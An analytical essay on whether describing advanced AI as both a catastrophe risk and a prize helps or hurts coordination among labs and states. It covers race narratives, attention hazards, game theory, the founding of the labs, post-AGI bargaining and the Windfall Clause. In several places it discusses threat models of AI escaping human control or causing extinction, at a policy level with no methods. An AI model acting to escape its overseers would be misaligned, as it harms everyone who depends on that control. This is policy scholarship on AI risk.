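# Presenting advanced AI as both a danger and a prize: does it help or hurt safety coordination?

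## What it means to present AI as both a danger and a prize

Dual framing means presenting advanced AI as both a possible catastrophe and an enormous prize. Company leaders, governments and researchers all do it, sometimes within a paragraph and sometimes in statements made years apart. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Our principles* (2026), he predicted that AI would extend human abilities far more than steam power or electricity had.

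The claims that advanced AI is a danger and that it is a prize are compatible. Many people believe both because they expect AI to become extremely capable, and a technology that could cure most diseases might also be able to escape its makers' control. The dispute is over how presenting AI as both affects safety coordination, meaning agreement among rival companies or states to accept limits, checks or a slower pace for the sake of safety.

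Dual framing is a way of talking about a technology, which makes it different from the older term "dual use." A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications, however people describe it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on competition between the United States and China over AI, uses the term in that sense and connects it to a practical problem of arms control. The harder it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, the more an inspector has to see to check that a country is keeping its word. Dual framing doesn't have to involve military uses. For example, a speaker can hope that an AI system will discover new medicines and fear that the same system will escape human control.

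People in these debates use several names for advanced AI, and the choice of name affects the message. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a change might spread gradually, in which case countries that trail in development could still keep rough military parity. Only a very rapid leap in capability, which they associate with superintelligence, would give the first developer a lead that others could not match. The word "superintelligence" therefore often implies that the first developer gets the prize.

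The companies that build the most capable AI models are called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The catastrophe that most concerns their critics, and often their own leaders, is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose aims differ from theirs.

### Four parts of the message

The message that AI is both a danger and a prize has four parts that a speaker can change independently: how large the danger is, how large the prize is, who gets the prize, and whether the speaker names a rival.

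The danger can range from fraud and faked videos to the death of everyone, and the prize from a more productive office to the end of most disease. A speaker can describe a large danger and a small prize, or the reverse.

Who gets the prize matters at least as much as how big it is. The prize may be winner-take-all, going mainly to whoever builds advanced AI first, or it may be shared, either because all parties would enjoy it whoever builds it or because they agree to divide it. A cure for cancer can do as much good in a country that did not discover it, whereas military superiority is worth having only if others lack it. The most extreme winner-take-all prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as an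 advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The same essay notes that advocates of racing tend to use milder words. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, which would then distribute the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. His proposal combines winner-take-all power with benefits that are shared on conditions.

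A race narrative is the claim that companies or countries are in a contest for AI that one of them will win. Speakers can warn against a race without naming anyone in it, or name China without mentioning any danger from the technology. Naming a rival seems to have its own effect. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI companies, said his policy conversations in Washington go "very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, 2023). This is the impression of one man with money at stake, but it is a good reason to treat the rival as a separate part of the message.

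### Four texts

The clearest example of presenting AI only as a danger is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, whose signatories urged the world to give the danger of AI wiping out humanity the same kind of priority as nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with AI professors from Chinese universities; Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers kept the statement short because, as they explained in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. But the statement mentioned no prize, rival or policy, so people with opposite plans could sign it.

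OpenAI's 2018 Charter presents AGI as both a danger and a shared prize. The company said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it worried that the last stage of development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also explained that it had a cap on its shareholders' returns at the time, both to share the benefits and to weaken its own temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

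Alongside its promises of restraint, the Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough. Altman's principles of 2026 keep the danger and the shared prize but contain no promise to stop and assist. OpenAI instead expects that it will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Over eight years, OpenAI kept much the same broad framing but made the commitment attached to it vaguer.

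Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented AI as both a danger and a winner-take-all prize in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence brings both a risk of self-destruction and a decisive military advantage. The United States must therefore reach it before the Chinese Communist Party, he argued, and should offer to share the peaceful benefits once its victory is clear.

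In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) presented AI as a prize to win before a rival does, but dismissed the danger of extinction as a "superstitious handwave". He opposed new restrictions on AI companies and borrowed his strategy towards China from Ronald Reagan: "We win, they lose." He thought the greatest risk was that China would win. Because that danger comes only from losing, it gives nobody a reason to slow down. Dual framing in the strict sense requires a danger that would also affect the winner.

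Only the Charter and Aschenbrenner's chapter fully meet that test, and they pair the danger with opposite kinds of prize. This difference confuses much of the argument about dual framing, because critics tend to have something like Aschenbrenner's version in mind, while defenders tend to have something like the Charter's.

### Where dual framing falls among the three doctrines

A framing is what a speaker presents, and it may leave out part of what the speaker expects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies expectations, sorting experts' published statements into three groups by what they predict. Two of its four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the classification does not depend on agreeing with that aim.

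Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that AI systems will take over AI research itself, so even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. In their view, the leader then uses those systems for military research and becomes able to disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. This reasoning holds only if the builders keep control of their systems.

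Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed but reject the assumption. They think people are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it, and that the result will be human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power over its own future. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most human work, perhaps with very fast growth or mass unemployment, but they think that separate states, a recognisable economy and the balance of power will survive.

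Dual framing combines predictions from more than one of the three doctrines. The danger comes from the extinction doctrine, and the prize can come from either of the others. The prize is winner-take-all in the dominance doctrine, while in the replacement doctrine it is large gains in wealth and science that rivals could in principle share. Amodei, for example, appears under all three headings, for his hope that democracies can turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of disaster, and an essay in which AI speeds up science without overturning the political order.

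In the paper's 2026 published version, Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way. They say Aschenbrenner fits one doctrine relatively cleanly, but even that is doubtful, since he spends a good part of his chapter on the danger of losing control in a close race. The categories seem to describe the actions people favor more accurately than the full range of their fears.

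They also foresee friction between countries that adopt different doctrines. A government that believes in dominance might go to extreme lengths to stop other countries' AI projects, and a government that expects only replacement would see those measures as unnecessary and provocative. Presenting AI as both a danger and a prize can cause similar friction, because some listeners may take away only the danger and others only the prize.

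### What would count as helping or hurting

A message helps safety coordination if it leads rivals to accept limits, checks or delays that they would otherwise have refused, and hurts if it leads them to refuse or abandon ones they would otherwise have accepted. Companies would compete over AI even if nobody called it a danger or a prize, so a race that follows a speech is weak evidence that the speech caused the race.

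Among frontier labs, help might mean common safety tests before release, or one lab carrying out a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter. A lab cutting its testing short because a competitor is about to launch would be a sign of harm. Among states, help would be an agreement that each side can check. Harm would be a secret crash programme or, in the worst case that Katzke and Futerman consider, an attack on a rival's data centres by a government that fears permanent subjection. The public can affect coordination by rewarding or punishing politicians. Support for safety rules and for agreements with a rival country would be signs of help, while support for racing, or indifference to warnings that sound like advertising, would be signs of harm.

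Of these outcomes, an agreement backed by inspections matters more than a summit declaration, and either matters more than a shift of a few points in a survey. Audiences can also respond to the same message in opposite ways. A speech that makes voters favour regulation might persuade a defence ministry that AI is worth racing for.

Whether labs or states can coordinate depends partly on what each would do if it trusted the other, and two standard games describe the possibilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the story behind the name, police question two suspects separately. Each confesses because that shortens his own sentence whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate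 if it is confident that the other will. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare, even though he would prefer a share of the stag.

What a treaty has to achieve depends on whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because it is so dangerous that each state would hold back if it believed the other was holding back. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still work, since they would only need to give each state that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is complying, so a treaty also needs penalties or rewards that make complying the better choice. How people talk about AI affects which game states think they are in. Defection looks worse, even against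 a trusting rival, when people describe a catastrophe that would strike the winner too, and better when they describe a winner-take-all prize.

This leads to three views of dual framing. The first is that it speeds up the race, because the prize is a reason to develop advanced AI first and the danger is a reason to keep it out of a rival's hands. The second is that it makes bargains possible, because the danger gives rivals a motive for restraint and the prize gives them something to divide. The third is that one half of the message should be dropped, though people who hold this view disagree about which half.

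The views differ on four points. The first is whether a larger prize cancels out a larger danger when a lab or a state decides how fast to go. The second is how the public responds, which researchers can study with survey experiments, showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing the answers. The third is how governments have acted on each half of the message. The fourth is whether anyone believes a warning from a company that is itself in the race. Such a company can easily issue a warning, so its credibility depends heavily on whether it also sends costly signals, which are acts that would be expensive for someone who did not mean the warning, such as holding back a profitable model.

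## The case that the double message speeds up the race

Anyone who warns that a machine could overpower humanity is also saying that the machine would be extremely powerful. Some listeners take this as a reason to keep away from it, but those who want that power, or fear a rival who wants it, take it as a reason to build the machine first. They hire researchers, buy chips or ask a legislature for money. Their rivals notice, grow more afraid and do the same, until each side can cite the other's efforts as proof that it was right to hurry.

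Most people who argue that dual framing speeds up the race think advanced AI is dangerous, which is why a race worries them. Their argument doesn't require accusing anyone of bad faith. But it depends on several steps that may not happen. Listeners may not believe the warning, or may believe it and hold back from racing. A foreign government may not be paying attention to the message, or may already have been racing for its own reasons.

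### Attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the start of this chain an attention hazard. People create one when they draw attention to an especially potent idea and thereby increase the risk, even though the idea was already public. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists it among the ways true information can do harm. A more obvious one is publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Sometimes a general idea is enough to do harm. For example, a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb can work out the details.

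Bostrom's explanation is that an enemy has countless ways to do harm and has to find out which would work best. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viral attacks, they hint that viruses are more worth investigating than conventional explosives. The better the experts are at finding their own country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the enemy.

Governments and investors also have to choose which technologies to fund. Fusion, gene editing and quantum computing compete with AI for the same money, and eminent scientists make AI stand out when they say it might end the world. The comparison with viral weapons is imperfect, because those weapons have little to offer anyone who doesn't want to hurt people, whereas AI would attract investors even if nobody had called it dangerous. Warnings can at most add to that interest, and they presumably add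 less as AI becomes more famous.

Bostrom did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He noted that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who discovers one may infer that the idea is valuable. He also allowed that thinking about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or something comparably final, might do more harm than good. He expressed only the hope that it helps on balance, writing that "one likes to believe" it does.

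His own later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is an awkward case because it is a long warning about AI that also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became popular in US policy circles during the Biden administration, together with the belief that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. The concept became part of the case for racing, but it is much harder to say whether officials would have raced less without it, since they already had ordinary reasons to want better technology than China's.

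### How talk of a race might start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the risks of talking about an AI race separately from the risks of running one. Competitors in a real race have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and they are more likely to come into conflict. But talk of a race could cost a country its safeguards even if nobody is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on the earlier paper, warns that people who see AI research as a fierce competition may sweep aside, as "impediments", considerations that would otherwise slow them down.

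In slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh sketched how such a contest could become real. At the time, he saw many separate competitions in AI with changing leaders, and AGI was still speculative. But if AGI one day seemed imminent, people might wonder whether there was room for more than one winner and whether the first could gain an unassailable lead. "Beliefs matter," he wrote, because if enough people think such a lead is possible, they may race for it even if they are wrong.

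Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that over the previous two years AI labs and their investors had moved from describing benefits for all humanity to describing a zero-sum contest with China. They were addressing officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders were listening too. Werner argued that if those leaders accepted that whoever falls behind in AI will live permanently under the winner's values, they might spend heavily on catching up or steal model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. If they despaired of catching up, they would have a motive to stop everyone, perhaps by disrupting advanced chip production or moving against Taiwan. Americans would see any of these responses as proof that they had been right about China, and would speed up.

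Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but objects to the rhetoric. The essay's evidence for the loop includes China's curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund that China announced in May 2024. Both are consistent with the loop, but they also came after American restrictions on selling chips to China. Losing access to foreign chips would give a government reason to make its own, even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

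The nuclear comparison has a similar problem. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* uses the Soviet reaction to the Manhattan Project and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a model for how a rival would respond to an American bid for decisive advantage. But Soviet leaders were reacting to a weapon that had just destroyed two cities, and foreign governments may well not believe warnings about superintelligence, a weapon that nobody has built.

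Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), where he writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the story dangerous partly because it might come true, since people who prepare for a race give others a reason to join it. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar view from essays published by a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics. The contributors think the arms-race framing gets its power less from being accurate than from being self-fulfilling.

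Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the fullest recent version of the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it might feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold. The United States would then have provoked a contest that it could lose, or that could end in nuclear war because each side feared a sudden shift in power.

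Their third danger is loss of control. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, they argue, so the least cautious competitor may win. Everyone would have less time for research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Money would move from safety to speed. Secrecy would make public debate harder, and American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together on safety.

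All this describes what a race would do, but there is much less evidence that talk would bring China into one. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China still wasn't racing to superintelligence in October 2026, that counts somewhat against the argument, because China had by then been exposed to both messages for years. American companies and defence officials have talked about an AI race with China since the late 2010s, and the 2023 statement on extinction risk had signatories at Chinese universities. The effect may be slow, or Chinese leaders may not yet have taken the idea of superintelligence seriously.

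Transformer reports one piece of more direct testimony. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on China, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, and the article's author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but it suggests that race talk can weaken people urging caution even if it doesn't persuade a country's leaders to hurry. The opening that the participant objected to named a prize and implied a rival but didn't mention any danger from AI, so the remark is evidence against the race narrative more than against warnings.

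Some observers, including the historian Niall Ferguson, think the race is already real. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If he is right, speakers who mention a race are mostly describing one that already exists, and better wording would do little to stop it. A passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues disputes the race between states but accepts the one between companies, most of which are headquartered in the United States. Among companies, any effect of a frightening or enticing message comes on top of strong commercial pressure.

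### Taking the danger seriously means taking the prize seriously

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win the race, made the most troubling version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. He called it fanciful to hope, as many people do, that governments will agree to limits once they understand how dangerous AI is. If Washington and Beijing believed in AGI strongly enough to take its dangers seriously, he argued, they would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake, and that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. Any agreement would then be unstable in a close race, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to.

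The argument is strong because the fear of advanced AI and the ambition to build it share a premise. A defence minister who worries about losing control of a superintelligence has to believe that it could outwit governments and armies, and will quickly think about what an obedient one could do to an enemy. The only way to convey the danger without the prize would be to convince the minister that nobody could keep such a system obedient, which is harder to prove than that it would be powerful.

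Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has any experience of it. This complacency may lead states to underestimate the danger of rogue AI, but it may also make them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme. If so, a successful warning would make states take rogue AI more seriously, but also make them more likely to attack a rival's programme.

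Aschenbrenner's claim leaves open which motive grows faster. Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a stag hunt, accept the same premise about military advantage but think the danger should outweigh that advantage for a state that puts survival first. By contrast, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that Rendall and his co-authors quote. A later section takes up the game-theory question of whether a rational government would make that choice, but real officials might make it even if they shouldn't.

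Aschenbrenner's remedy was for the United States to build a healthy lead, so that it could "cash in" part of it by pausing to work on safety. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt nearly every step of this plan. They argue that China might launch a preventive war before the lead became decisive, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety.

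Bostrom raised an older objection in his paper on information hazards, in a passage about weapons research. Secrets may leak faster as the gap between countries widens, because it is hard to hide work that is several generations ahead. A leader that hurries might therefore bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner without widening its lead. If the technology reaches a ceiling, the leader also gets there sooner, and everyone else catches up. Bostrom suggested that a leader might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to speed up now so that it can slow down later, which makes sense only if the extra lead lasts until then. A person can therefore accept his claim that fear and ambition come together and still reject his advice.

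### Amodei's glittering prize

Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes a different obstacle to restraint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of AI written as a companion to an earlier one on its benefits. He writes that AI is "so powerful, such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraints at all, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the essay's bleakest passage. He was thinking of the money, "literally trillions of dollars per year", and of the trouble that even modest measures such as chip export controls had met in Washington.

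The passage suggests that warnings may fail to slow a race, at least when listeners also hear how much there is to gain. It doesn't show that warnings speed one up, because companies would chase that money even if nobody had warned them. It is also a notable admission by the head of a frontier lab of how weak the danger half of the message can be.

Amodei also thinks that some warnings made matters worse by provoking a backlash, a problem that has little to do with attention hazards. He believes that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. After the backlash, opportunity rather than risk was driving many political decisions by 2025 and 2026.

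These two explanations of how a warning can backfire lead to opposite advice. If warnings backfire by advertising AI's power, a sober and convincing one does the most harm, because more people who control money and armies will believe it. A sober warning is the safest kind if the problem is backlash. Amodei's account is plausible, but it favors the kind of warning he gives in his own work, and the political change he describes has other possible causes, including a change of president and the money he mentions himself.

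His conclusion is closer to Aschenbrenner's than his tone suggests. He thinks stopping AI or slowing it substantially is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. He would deny those countries chips and let democracies use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. His example shows that a person can believe AI might be catastrophic, describe the trap in detail and still recommend being first.

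### Warnings and the founding of the labs

The best evidence that warnings can prompt people to race comes from the history of the AI companies. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that people who believe unaligned AI could destroy humanity think it important to align AI before that happens. Those who also believe they are more careful than their competitors have a reason to want to be first, even if the competitor they fear is a careless company across town rather than China.

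Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg considered AI the leading threat to humanity this century. The company's early investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Thiel was also funding the research institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, and the DeepMind founders had approached Thiel through a conference that the institute ran. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded Tallinn that AI was dangerous. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop, but he was also describing events he was there for.

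The evidence is better for OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its early emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015.

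Altman's private email is more trustworthy than a later public account of his motives would be. But he was pitching the project to Musk, a rich man well known for fearing AI, so he had good reason to put it in those terms. Fear of AI might have been Altman's own motive, the argument most likely to bring in Musk, or both. In each case, that fear helped to start the company.

People worried about AI helped to fund DeepMind, and others with similar worries founded OpenAI, partly because Google owned DeepMind. Anthropic began in a similar way. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and Transformer reports that researchers alarmed by the company's pace of progress left to found Anthropic, which became a competitor. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a 2025 essay for the magazine Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argued from this kind of history that the people who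 most feared AI had failed by their own standards and had helped to speed up the technology they wanted to slow.

The natural reply is that somebody would have built these systems anyway. Google had a deep-learning team by 2011. The image-recognition breakthrough that convinced much of the field came from the University of Toronto in 2012, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. None of this depended on anyone's fear of extinction. Amodei holds a strong version of this view. He thinks powerful AI has such a simple formula that if one company doesn't build it, others will nearly as fast.

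The reply that AI was coming soon anyway is convenient for people who run AI companies, and it was part of Altman's case for starting one. If it was true, a careful new lab sped up AI's arrival only slightly and might have made the result safer. If it was false, the founders helped bring about the danger they feared. This belief justified founding the labs and would also clear them of having sped up the race, so the founders' confidence in it can't settle the question.

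To blame the warnings for speeding up the race, someone would have to show that particular founders and investors would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The emails and the early funding of DeepMind are partial evidence of this. It is much harder to show that no equally ambitious project would soon have hired the same researchers, which the argument also requires. Google already had most of what it needed to build a product like ChatGPT, but it is unclear how long it would have waited to scale up the technology and release the result if OpenAI had not existed.

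That delay matters for governments as well as companies, since Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out. The warnings would be a minor factor in the race if the delay were six months, but one of its main causes if it were five years. Even then, the safety research done inside the labs by people worried about AI would have to be weighed against that harm.

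Even if warnings sped up the race a lot in 2010 or 2015, they may not do so today. Back then, a persuasive essay could help a lab find its first investors. AI companies can now raise money without appealing to fear, and the people who could still learn from a warning that AI might be a decisive weapon are mostly in governments.

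## The case that the double message makes bargains possible

Governments that see advanced AI as both a danger and a prize have a motive to race, but they also have a reason to accept limits and something to offer one another in return. On this view, a deal depends on both parts of the message. A diplomat who brings only warnings has to ask poorer countries to hold back from a technology that might make them rich, to prevent a catastrophe they may not believe in. If the diplomat talks only about benefits, there is plenty to share but no reason to ask for inspections.

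Fear alone has sometimes been enough to get countries to accept limits. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, without dividing any prize. But all three already had nuclear weapons and kept them. A prize matters more when limits burden some parties much more than others, as limits on frontier AI probably would. Those limits could lock in the leaders' advantage, so everyone else would want something in return for agreeing.

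### Why a bigger prize might be easier to share

In a conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, imagined that humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argued that fighting over them might then seem silly, since cooperating would be a safer way to become much better off. A "Paretotopian" future is one that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

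Drexler set out the reasoning in an essay also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). Suppose two rivals each hold half of all resources, and each values every doubling of its holdings equally (logarithmic utility). If total resources grow by 50%, an even split leaves each rival with 1.5 times what it had. A rival that grabs 90% of the new total gets 2.7 times what it had. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is nearly two and a half times the gain from an even split, and the other rival loses most of what it started with.

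If total resources grow a thousandfold instead, an even split makes each rival 1,000 times richer, while taking 90% makes one of them 1,800 times richer. The larger share now adds less than a tenth to the value of the gain. An aggressor with even a one-in-ten chance of losing its whole gain in a war would do better to split evenly.

The result depends on rivals making one big decision about the whole expansion. Drexler concedes in a footnote that a series of smaller decisions would be different, and that most people care more about doubling their present wealth than about doubling a huge windfall. If AI makes the world richer gradually, each year's choice could look more like the 50% case, in which greed brings large gains.

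Drexler also admits that some people want power over others, which more resources would not satisfy. He claims that countries could defend themselves securely even if some had far more resources than others, but does not give his argument for this in the essay. This is a large omission, since governments that race for AI often do so because they fear an attack or permanent subjection. Rendall and colleagues accept that abundance might remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but point out that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on countries growing at different rates.

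### Dividing the gains before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that some bargains have to be made early. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trustworthy superintelligence to help with many of the problems that would follow, but some solutions cannot wait for that help, including agreements to share power after AGI. While nobody knows who will come out ahead, each party has a selfish reason to want a fair division of power, but the eventual winner may not.

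Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a worked example. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Both know that the odds are even, and both have logarithmic utility. The gamble is therefore worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), while an even split would give each 5,000.

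At even odds, each country would accept as little as 1% of the total, which leaves 98% as the gains from a deal. Those gains shrink as one side pulls ahead, to about 60% of the total when the leader has a 90% chance of winning and about 9% at 99%. The leader would reject an even split once its chance passes roughly 92%.

Waiting therefore tends to hurt even the leader. New information could make the odds more or less even, but the gains from a deal shrink on average. A trailing country should be able to offer the leader a large enough share to make signing now worthwhile.

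The calculation requires the two countries to agree about their chances. If both thought they were 90% likely to win, each would demand about 4,000 of the 10,000 units, and a deal would still be possible. If both put their chances at 95%, each would demand more than 6,000, and no division could satisfy both. National leaders can easily be that confident, particularly if advisers on both sides have been telling them they are winning.

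The example also leaves out any risk that the race ends in catastrophe for both countries. Such a risk would make the gamble worth less and a deal more attractive, as long as the deal made the catastrophe less likely. This is how presenting AI as both a danger and a prize is supposed to help countries reach a deal.

The hard part is enforcement. If a power becomes confident that it can take nearly everything by breaking the agreement, sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, watching each other and retaliating against small violations before either gets far ahead. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent, since it restricted defences so that both superpowers would stay vulnerable. Or the powers could limit a deal to resources likely to matter within about 20 years and then renegotiate, although both might race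 for a better bargaining position as the deadline approached.

Forethought's more exotic suggestions include AI systems that would enforce a deal's terms even against the country that built them, and a jointly built military under AI control. Rendall and his co-authors also think AGI might help states make binding commitments and monitor arms control. But states would have to trust these systems completely, when the main danger under discussion is that people will be unable to control advanced AI. Forethought considers resource-sharing deals between major powers both the most promising and the hardest to bring about of the early deals it examined.

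### The Windfall Clause

Companies could make a smaller bargain without waiting for governments. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. They use 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a rough threshold for a windfall. The payments rise on a sliding scale like an income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. They offer these rates as an illustration:

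| Slice of annual profits, as a share of gross world product | Portion of that slice given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

A company whose profits equalled 2% of gross world product would pay about a tenth of those profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have paid nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate.

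Much of the proposal's appeal is that a company would probably never have to pay. A shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), considers a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but because that outcome is unlikely and far off, the promise would cost it about $650 million at the time of signing. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave away in 2015. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers and would give governments less reason to seize its assets. The public would get a kind of insurance against losing work to machines. People in countries without a leading AI company would benefit too, whereas a tax would mostly go to the company's home country.

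The windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if they win the race, was originally meant to spread wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found that it could also make competition safer. In their model, companies can get ahead by neglecting safety, and a disaster leaves all of them with nothing. If the winner has to give part of its profits to causes that the losers also value, losing is less bad, so companies have less reason to neglect safety. Companies gained more from signing when the race was more dangerous, for example because there were more competitors or their abilities were closer. In the most dangerous races, a company would sign even if it thought the donations were only slightly better than a disaster.

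In the model, which formalizes the bargaining argument, companies become more willing to share the prize as the danger grows. The model assumes that they understand the danger and that it threatens them all equally. Bova and colleagues advise against deliberately making a race more dangerous to encourage companies to sign an agreement, because the negotiations might fail.

They suggest that the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no company can benefit from a safer race without signing. This could be hard to arrange because new companies keep entering the industry. A company far enough ahead to win without taking risks would also have little reason to sign.

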